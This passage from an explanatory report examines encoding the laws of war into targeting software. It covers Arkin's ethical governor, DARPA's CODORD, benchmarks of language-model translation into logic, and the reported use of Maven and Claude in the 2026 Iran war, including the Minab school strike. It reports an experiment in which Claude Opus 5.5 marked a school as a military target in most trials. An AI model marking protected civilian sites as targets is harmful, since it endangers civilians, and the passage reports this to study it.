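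*Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (Oxford, 2026) describes "rulebooks", a method that avoids both failures. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published it in February 2026. Designers state which rules outrank others, which are equal and which cannot be compared. The robot then picks the action that does best on the highest-ranked rules and uses lower ones only to break ties. If designers rank patients first, then staff, then time, the patrol turns back.

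Rulebooks also let a regulator set the top rules and a manufacturer add others beneath them. That suits armed forces, whose mission orders may narrow but not widen what the law allows. However, the researchers tested the method on planning for robots, not on orders to fire. A strict ranking can also give harsh results. If patients rank above staff, the software would endanger 50 aid workers to spare one patient. Putting both groups in the same rank would avoid this, but that is a moral decision, and the logic works equally well with either ranking.

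### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a weapon is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech prototyped in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the program that controls a robot and the robot's weapons, and can block an attack the program proposes.

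The governor stores each constraint as a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a description for the operator, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. One prohibition has the condition "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which holds when the system has identified a target close to a protected cultural site. Constraints from the laws of war persist across missions, and changing one requires permission from two people. Rules of engagement are kept in a separate store for each mission.

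When the robot proposes an attack, the governor checks the active constraints in a fixed order:

1. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
2. If no obligation requires the attack, it also blocks it.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a way to attack that causes acceptable harm, and blocks the attack if there is none.

This order would settle the patrol's conflict at once, because prohibitions always take precedence. The second step is stricter than the law because it blocks attacks that are merely permitted. The logic is simple. Arkin told Robohub that it "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

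The third step starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program tries different release positions, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings from the weapon's blast radius. It keeps the position with the least harm. If that is still too much, it tries a less effective weapon. "Too much" depends on a table that compares harm with the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

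| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The developers called these values purely hypothetical. No amount of civilian harm would be excessive for a target rated 5, because "High" is the table's top category. The most important decision for an army using such a table would be which targets to rate 5.

### What the simulations tested

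The developers demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone whose control program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The developers rated the military necessity of targets in the area as 2, or relatively low, but called it moderate when describing this scenario. Under their own table, that discrepancy could change the harm allowed from low to medium.

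In these demonstrations, the governor applied its constraints as designed when it received correct descriptions of the scene. They did not test whether a drone could produce those descriptions, and the developers listed accurate target identification as a major assumption. In the cemetery demonstration, the software's input already identified the mourners as enemy soldiers, whereas a real drone would have to distinguish them from a grieving family.

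The design guards against uncertain identifications by having the robot's sensors give each one a degree of certainty. The governor allows an attack only if that certainty is above a threshold set for the mission. Even if the certainties are accurate, a threshold of 0.95 could mean that one in 20 approved targets is wrong. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and check whether the sensors are right 95 per cent of the time when they report 0.95.

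It is unclear what the US military did with the work. Arkin told Hyman, a technology journalist, that researchers in his position finish a project, hand it in and "get little or no feedback".

### Who counts as a civilian

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. The main modern text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. Under it, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and civilians are protected from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty thus contains a default rule with an exception:

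- person(x) : civilian(x) / civilian(x)
- civilian(x) and not taking-part(x) → F attack(x)

Under the first line, a person is a civilian unless something shows otherwise. When applying the second, a system that makes the closed-world assumption treats a lack of evidence that someone is taking part as proof that they are not. The assumption protects people here, but it endangered them in the Patriot's classification criteria, because there the system lacked evidence that an aircraft was friendly. A programmer therefore has to choose the default separately for each condition and ask who gets hurt if the information is missing.

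A computer can easily check some conditions, such as whether a target is inside the mission area or at a listed protected site. *Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate*, a 2024 article, describes a case in which checking location is almost sufficient. If unmanned fighters attack only inside airspace closed to civilian traffic, every aircraft there should be military. The article adds that the crew of a modern fighter cannot surrender except by bailing out, so the software doesn't have to recognise a surrender.

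This is a good argument for treating air combat separately from combat in a crowded street. But it assumes that the airspace is closed to civilian traffic, and an airliner can still stray into it. The argument also covers only aircraft that are not friendly. In 2003 a Patriot shot down a friendly Tornado that was in military airspace with a dead transponder, so a check on its location would not have saved the crew.

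The condition that is hard to evaluate in the field is taking-part(x). Someone firing a rifle at soldiers is taking part, and someone selling them bread is not. A driver taking ammunition to the front is a less clear case, and whether an attack on the driver is lawful may depend on how near the front is and what the driver knows. The roboticist Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), objected that "we do not have an adequate definition of a civilian" to translate into code. A computer can follow any procedure written in enough detail, but nobody has written one for this decision. When the software can't tell, it can safely follow the default and hold fire. A force that did so in every doubtful case would be very restrained, but an enemy who knew the rule would have an obvious reason to make its fighters hard to tell from civilians.

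### When harm is "excessive"

Under the principle of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be, in the Protocol's words, "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Software can help with the first half of that comparison. Suppose a mortar crew is firing from the ground floor of a building with 40 residents, and half of them are usually at home at that hour. If the chosen bomb would kill a quarter of the people inside, the expected number of civilian deaths is:

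40 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5

A smaller weapon might reduce this to one, and attacking after the crew has moved into the open might reduce it to zero. The law requires attackers to look for such alternatives, and a computer can compare thousands of them quickly. Critics of autonomous weapons have called this the easy proportionality problem and the decision whether to attack at all the hard one.

There is no agreed formula, in the treaty or elsewhere, for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Whether five deaths are excessive depends on the value of silencing the mortar, which depends on whom it is shelling and what else could stop it. A headquarters could order that no attack on a single mortar may put more than two civilians at risk, and software could enforce that limit without the lapses that fatigue and anger cause in people. That would be useful, but the limit would be the headquarters'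 policy and could not be derived from the treaty. A proof that an attack satisfies the limit would therefore not prove that the attack is lawful.

### Frightened soldiers and fearless machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot could follow the laws of war better than people do, though he doesn't claim it would follow them perfectly. He gives six reasons. The main one is that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when the situation is unclear. It could also have better sensors, combine information faster, act without anger or panic, avoid forcing new evidence to fit earlier assumptions, and report misconduct by the soldiers working beside it.

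His evidence on people comes largely from a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

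These figures are alarming, but a comparison with machines would also need to measure how often a machine would attack the wrong person. The 10 per cent also includes people who needlessly damaged property or kicked someone, which is misconduct of a different kind from the unlawful killings that the governor was meant to stop.

The argument from fear is better, because a frightened soldier may shoot first. But a pilot who flies a drone from another continent is in no danger either, so an army can remove the fear without removing the person. Arkin replies that operators far from the battlefield may stop thinking of their targets as human beings, and he cites reports of civilian deaths for which drone crews were blamed. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks remote control is enough, but it doesn't establish that a program would have spared those civilians.

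A machine can also persist in a mistake without having emotions. Arkin gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They are thought to have done so partly because, under stress, they fitted new information to what they already believed. Patriot's software is not subject to stress, but it classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile.

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have admitted, at least in restricted settings, but argues that such targeting still fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. If he is right, better accuracy would not be enough to justify it. Other opponents hold that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, however well the machine performs. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* starts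 from the assumption that people will go on fighting wars, and if that is so, refusing to use a safer weapon also leads to deaths. People who put dignity first and people who count deaths could agree on every fact about the governor and still disagree about using it.

Arkin and his opponents disagree less about policy. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin called for a moratorium instead of a ban, followed by a gradual introduction once the open questions were answered. He also suggested software that advises human soldiers on the ethics of a decision. Some of his opponents also want research money spent on improving human decisions.

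The governor seems most defensible as an adviser that can only object to an attack. If it objects wrongly, the soldiers lose a target or some time. If it misses a violation, they are no worse off than without it, as long as they don't treat the lack of an objection as approval. That may be hard to prevent, given how Patriot crews were trained to trust their screens.

Arkin's own list of unsolved problems includes translating treaties into a form machines can use, telling combatants from non-combatants, and making clear who is responsible for what the machine does. DARPA later began to fund work on translating treaties.

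### CODORD: from English orders to logic

DARPA's CODORD programme takes its name from its 2024 call for proposals, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*. In slides for a briefing that October, Grosof (2024) estimated that writing rules by hand costs roughly $100 to $10,000 per statement and that getting each one right takes days or months of work.

Under CODORD's proposal, a person types a sentence in English, a language model translates it into one or more logical statements, and the person corrects them. A separate logic-based reasoning engine then answers questions and explains its answers. The logical language has to support exceptions and priorities between conflicting rules.

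In an example order from the slides, Colonel Smith permits Major Kinjay to air-drop equipment packages if operation Blue Falcon gets the green light. The order is revocable, so the logical version labels it as a default. But the logical version also limits the drop to map sector 578306, which the English sentence doesn't mention. The sector may have come from another document. A reviewer with only the sentence could not tell whether the limit was part of the order or a mistake.

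DARPA limited each award to $2 million, for two phases of 12 months with a planned start in February 2025. An independent team was to build the same rule sets by hand and with each contractor's tool, then compare them:

| Measure | End of phase 1 | End of phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to test questions | At most three times as many as with hand-written rules | No more than with hand-written rules |
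| Logical statements generated automatically | 40% | 80% |
| Human working time | At most twice that of hand-writing | No more than that of hand-writing |

These are modest targets for a hard problem. Phase 1 would count as a success even if the tool took twice as long as writing the rules by hand and produced three times as many errors. According to the slides, the test problems were also small, with 30 to 100 main English sentences at the end of phase 2.

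One award went to RTX BBN Technologies, a successor of the company that helped build DART. Intelligence Community News' *RTX BBN Technologies awarded DARPPA CODORD contract* describes its project, DONATELLO, as a tool that translates complex regulations into executable logic, with a person checking the result. Johns Hopkins University and Stony Brook University are partners. Brian Ulicny, who leads the project, said the aim was to build systems that can explain why an action is permitted or prohibited in ambiguous situations.

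The independent team was scheduled to finish its 18-month evaluation in August 2026. DARPA's programme page lists papers by three groups of contractors but no scores against the programme's targets. The papers deal with taxes, contracts, housing, immigration, medicine and airline baggage, so they are indirect evidence about rules of engagement.

### How often the translation is wrong

The clearest figures come from US tax law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 invented cases and nine sections of the tax code. Earlier researchers had edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated every section and case by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language. The computer gets all 100 cases right with these hand-written versions, so any mistake it makes with a new translation of the rules or facts must come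 from that translation.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, translating law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, translating facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translating law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, translating facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

In the "facts only" rows, the model used the hand-written law and was given five similar cases with their translations. Using logic reduced the number of wrong answers for both models, partly because a faulty program often fails to run and so gives no answer. When the question is whether to fire on a building, no answer is much better than a wrong one, because someone can then ask a lawyer.

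Jurayj and colleagues took this further by accepting an answer only when two methods agreed. Under this rule, GPT-4.1, an older model, got 47 cases right and none wrong, but left 53 unanswered. A system with a true error rate of 5 per cent could plausibly give 47 answers without an error.

Scores fall sharply on harder cases. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,232 questions for *DeonticBench* and picked out the most difficult. The best score on the hard tax calculations was 44.4 per cent, but there were only 35 cases, so the margin of error was about 16 points either way. Most failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers took the tax calculations that three leading models never got right and compared the models' programs with correct ones. When the models had no worked examples to imitate, 52 per cent of the errors came from wrongly encoded facts, 35 per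 cent from the wrong rule and 13 per cent from arithmetic. In housing law, where statutes differ from state to state, the wrong rule accounted for more than 90 per cent of the errors.

Letting models search the text of the law helps strong models but can make weaker ones worse. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) stored the law in a file that the model could search, instead of putting all of it in the prompt. GPT-5.2, answering without translating into logic, rose from 30 to 60 per cent correct on hard tax cases. Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller model, fell from 34 to 11 per cent. The researchers counted cases unfinished after ten minutes as wrong, which may explain some of the fall.

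Exceptions are especially risky to translate into logic. In *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes facts, rules and exceptions in logic, and the software discards any that do not compile. If it discarded "unless the target is near a hospital", the general permission to fire would remain without that exception. The researchers recognise that discarding lines can lose important information. Compiling also checks only grammar, so a rule that permits exactly what the order forbids can still compile. A language model then uses the surviving program to give the final answer, so the result doesn't carry the guarantee of a logical proof. The researchers' best accuracy on tax questions was 74 per cent.

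By December 2026, newer models had overtaken all those tested, so current error rates are probably lower. Models would also fail less often on ordinary cases than on the hard ones. But the tax cases were clearer than most orders in war, and nobody in them was trying to mislead the software.

### Is stating the problem now the hard part?

Reasoning was seldom the main obstacle for rules of engagement, because a patrol's three orders need only a few steps of inference. It became even less of one in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The model supplied a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

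In mathematics, specialists can read a short formal statement, agree that it expresses the conjecture, and leave the long proof to a proof checker. For the patrol's order about hospitals, however, agreeing on the statement is most of the work. A proof checker can't determine whether 200 metres is the right distance or whether a first-aid tent should count as a hospital.

Lawyers can still test draft rules on hundreds of invented situations, see where they give absurd answers, and change them before anyone is in danger. CODORD's test questions serve much the same purpose. Language models could help by suggesting awkward cases, as well as by translating the rules into logic.

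Nobody can rehearse the facts in this way. Even with hand-written law and clearly described cases, o3 got 13 of 100 cases wrong and GPT-5 got nine wrong. A patrol has no such description and has to find out who is in the house, how far away the hospital is and whether the building on the map is still a hospital. If the hospital moved next door to the house last month and nobody updated the map, a better theorem prover will still conclude that the patrol may fire on the house.

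## Language models in the 2026 Iran war, and what a logical check could add

An outdated record may have led the United States to destroy a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that US forces were using AI more than in any earlier conflict, and critics soon suspected the software. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system mistook the school for a military building, but unnamed officials say that some staff relied on the software to detect outdated intelligence, and it did not. An automatic check against a list of protected sites could catch such an error only if the list itself were correct.

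### What Maven does

US forces use the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir, to find targets, rank them and assign weapons to them. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected the system to 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. A user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

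Language models let staff ask questions about the data in ordinary English, and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to CSIS, Maven's language functions have run on Claude, a model from Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks.

CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed and labour. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate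 or reduced harm.

### What officials say, and what unnamed sources say

Officials speaking on the record have described the tools in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action for it (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That could be true even if software had proposed every target, because a person who approves a proposal formally makes the decision.

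Accounts of Claude's part come mostly from unnamed sources, and they differ. Lyngaas's sources said Claude and similar tools flagged potential targets for commanders. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, which summarises documents, while Maven as a whole suggests targets and helps to rank them. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type and rank them by importance, but does not name a source. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about the same number that day, so someone may have confused the two figures.

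Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council in November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify and prioritise targets. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), the envoy relied on published reports, so the speech doesn't independently confirm them.

### The school in Minab

There is no final count of the dead at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. An independent fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the mission's total for two strikes as at least 178, including 22 in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 in Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. AP describes the 168 as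 mostly children, whereas Lyngaas gives 168 as the number of children killed.

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not have. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By mid-September the US administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the White House rejected the report.

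If the missile hit its intended target, the mistake was in choosing that target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a fence had separated the building from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command.

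In September, Bloomberg published a longer account based on interviews with officials, which Zee News summarises in *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. A US analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that targeting officials relied on satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But commercial pictures from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. Either the military's pictures were older than that or someone failed to recognise a school in them.

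### Has anyone shown that AI contributed?

In March, unnamed officials mostly said that AI was not to blame for the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. The sources thought the compound had probably been on such a list for years, whereas the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

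Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their account of the Pentagon's internal review. The officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the pace of the campaign and cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians. No one from those teams had reviewed the site.

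Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Paro and Yirak in the newsletter *Palantalk*.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven could have done so without malfunctioning, and Zee News reports no evidence of a malfunction. If the database listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven reasoned sensibly from a false premise, just as the dispatcher did in inferring a 15:00 arrival over a bridge that no longer existed.

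There is no public evidence that an AI model misidentified the school or that Claude processed the school's file. A separate claim, that people skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, is plausible. It comes from unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry, and Palantir disputes their account. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). ABNA, an Iranian news agency, reports in *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026) that the Pentagon had still not announced the results about nine months into the war.

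Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so even a simple search could have raised doubts.

A later experiment gives reason for less confidence. Vals, a company that tests AI models, gave several of them satellite pictures of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. When Vals told Claude that the pictures came from a video game, the rate was 72 per cent.

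The test does not show that Claude played any part in the strike. The prompt was also leading, since a model told to find military targets may mark whatever looks most likely. Vals counted any box that covered the school, which could include a box drawn too large around the base next door. A model asked whether the site had changed since 2013 might do much better. Still, a commander could not assume from these results that a model would identify a school just because it was visible in the picture.

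### One rule and four buildings

Suppose headquarters adds a single rule to its targeting software, that nobody may strike a site listed as protected:

listed-protected(x) → F strike(x)

Staff then propose four invented buildings as targets, three schools and an ammunition depot. If a building has no record, the software can either make the closed-world assumption and count it as not protected, or treat its status as unknown and ask a person.

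| Building | Record | Default "not protected" | Default "unknown, so ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | School, protected | Blocked | Blocked |
| School B | Barracks, not protected (entered in 2012) | Allowed | Allowed |
| School C | None | Allowed | Sent to a person |
| Depot D | None | Allowed | Sent to a person |

Under the rule, the software blocks the strike on School A whether a tired officer typed the wrong coordinates or a language model put the school on the list because it stands next to a radar. The check is equally reliable for the first target of the day and the thousandth.

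What happens to School C depends on the default. Asking a person is clearly safer, though someone then also has to look at Depot D. If the person asked only consults the same database, they will find nothing and may approve the strike anyway, so they need another source, such as a recent picture.

School B passes under both defaults because it has a record, but the record is false. Every inference about School B is valid, and the trace would show a correctly applied rule and a building listed as barracks. According to the accounts of the inquiry, the Minab school had the same problem, since the main database still listed it as a military facility. A protected-site check that relied on that database would have let the strike go ahead.

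The rule also ignores buildings near the target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Even with a correct record for the school, the rule would have allowed a large bomb on the nearest part of the base, so headquarters would need a second rule about distance.

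### Making old records expire

One remedy for School B is to give records an expiry date. If nobody has confirmed a record in the past year, the software treats it as missing and prompts the user for the information.

If 300 of 1,000 targets have expired records and each record takes half an hour to check, the checks take 150 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 19 people. That is little work for an armed force about to start a war, and it can do most of it before the first day.

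This matters for the argument that the war was too fast for careful review. According to an article on War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true if one person approves every target in turn. Twenty people working in parallel around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the opening day was exceptional. It was also the day for which planners had the most time to prepare. Haste is a weaker excuse for errors about a building that had been in the files for years than for errors about a missile launcher that appeared an hour earlier.

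Expiry dates are a weak safeguard if a reviewer can renew a record with one click, because School B will then get a new date and keep its old label. Something like this may have happened in Minab, where later reviews left the database unchanged. The software should accept a renewal only with new evidence, such as a picture from the past year.

A logical check could also look for contradictions. If one database lists a building as barracks and another lists it as a school, a rule that no building is both will expose the conflict. The 2019 note could not trigger such a rule because it was in a separate system. Even with the systems connected, an analyst's remark about new walls and entrances does not formally contradict "barracks", so someone would still have to work out what those changes imply about the building's use.

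A language model could help most here. It can read old notes, business listings and school websites in Persian, and flag any target that might have changed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are protected sites with false military records. A model flags seven of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Reviewers then have 57 buildings to check, of which about one in eight is a protected site. That is a far higher share of correct flags than in air passenger screening. The review takes about 28 hours and prevents seven mistaken strikes.

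The model should be able to add doubts but not remove them. If it could overrule a protected listing, one confident misreading could expose School A to attack, when the school was safe without the model.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well it works because they don't know how many anomalies it found, how many it missed and how many were false alarms.

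### COA-GPT: drafting plans with a language model

The US Army has also tried language models on an older problem, drafting courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a tool they developed at the Army Research Laboratory. A user gives it the mission, the terrain and the positions of both sides. The prompt also contains extracts from army doctrine, for example on flank attacks and area defence. The language model, at that time GPT-4 Turbo, returns several plans within seconds, and the user can pick one and ask for changes in English. COA-GPT needs only these extracts, not the hand-written rules that the earlier planning tool CADET needed.

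Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. They compared its results with those of a human expert and programs that had learned the game by trial and error, and concluded that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster.

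The opponent was easy. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings, its aircraft flew a fixed patrol, and it did not use deception. The scoring is also odd for a battle, since a unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed adds nothing to the total (10 − 10 = 0). Nothing in the simulation represents civilians. In some runs COA-GPT received human feedback in the form of two prepared instructions, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. Any improvement that followed was partly due to whoever wrote the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is so far behind the models of late 2026 that its results, good or bad, are weak evidence of what a current version could do.

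A later version of COA-GPT went to Fort Irwin in California in July 2026 for Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) explains that leaders could convey their intent by drawing on a shared map as well as by typing. The laboratory calls COA-GPT an experimental platform that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The announcement, published during the exercise, gave no performance figures. Useful figures would include the time staff then spent finding and correcting mistakes in the plans.

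COA-GPT's orders are unusually easy to check with logic. In the 2024 test, every order took one of two fixed forms, either "move this unit to this point and attack what it meets" or "engage this enemy unit", so software can check them without translating any English. It can confirm that the unit exists, that the target is on the enemy's side and that no tank is crossing a bridge too weak to hold it. These are the preconditions of a STRIPS action, and a language model can easily miss one in a plan for 16 units. But the checker would have to take the enemy's positions from the same list as the model, so if an artillery battery had moved overnight and the list had not been updated, both would have the wrong position.

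### What a solver adds to a language model

The best available figures on combining language models with logic come from legal rather than military work. The error rates below are calculated from the tax experiment by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, leaving out unanswered cases. These rates matter most to someone who has to act on an answer.

| Method | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 44% | 24% |
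| Model translates law and facts, solver answers | 17% | 20% |
| Model translates facts only, solver answers | 14% | 9% |

The solver made o3's answers much more reliable, but it hardly helped GPT-5 until the model was given hand-written law and worked examples. This is encouraging for protected sites, because the rule that covers them is short enough for a lawyer and an engineer to write together in an afternoon.

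Accepting an answer only when two methods agree is safer, but at GPT-4.1's rate of unanswered cases, people would have to decide on 530 of every 1,000 targets. That could be a sensible division of labour, but carrying out 1,000 strikes a day would then require a large staff.

### Assurance or false confidence

The main argument for such checks is that a program carries out every step, however heavy the workload. If Bloomberg's sources are right, nobody from the civilian harm teams looked at the Minab site, and software that blocked a target until they approved it would have forced someone to look. The trace would also help a later inquiry. The War on the Rocks article points out that the US inquiry into a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, and warns that an opaque AI system would make this impossible. A record such as "barracks, entered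 in 2012, never confirmed" would give investigators a starting point, and it might make an officer hesitate before the strike.

The same article proposes that a second AI system should act as a "live red team", testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This system could raise objections that no one has written as a rule, but its answers would lack a solver's guarantee. It would therefore work better alongside fixed rules than in place of them.

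The opposing argument is that a check changes how people behave. An officer who sees "no violation found" may conclude that the building is not a school, when the software has established only that no record lists it as one. Bloomberg's sources said staff already believed Maven performed a check that it did not. They would probably put even more trust in a system advertised as providing logical proofs, although *DeonticBench* showed that a program can run normally and still give a wrong answer.

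Two checks can also be less independent than they look. Suppose an image model misses one mislabelled school in ten, and a records check also misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, only one mislabelled school in 100 gets past both. But if the image model receives the database label along with the picture, a wrong label may lead it to classify a school as barracks. In the worst case, both checks miss the same schools, and one in ten still gets through with the officer seeing two passed checks.

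Both arguments are partly right, and which matters more depends on what the check replaces. Adding a protected-site rule to an existing human review is unlikely to do harm if the reviewers work as carefully as before. Using it to justify a smaller review team is dangerous, because the software is weakest on buildings whose records are wrong, which is where the team is most useful. The wording on the screen also matters, because "cleared" is more reassuring than "Listed as barracks in 2012, no later confirmation" but less accurate.

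An armed force could test this without endangering anyone. It would put 50 known schools, falsely recorded as military sites, into a practice list of 1,000 targets and give the list to two groups of trained staff, only one of which had the checker. If the group with the checker approved more of the schools, the checker's reassurance would be causing more wrong approvals than its checks prevented.

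## Who answers for a strike that a machine helped to choose

An officer might approve a strike on a school because the screen reads "no violation found". The Pentagon's position, as an official told Lyngaas in May 2026, is that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. But an officer who trusted a false record may not have committed a crime, and the main US policy on autonomy in weapons hardly covers the software that made the recommendation.

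### Directive 3000.09

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

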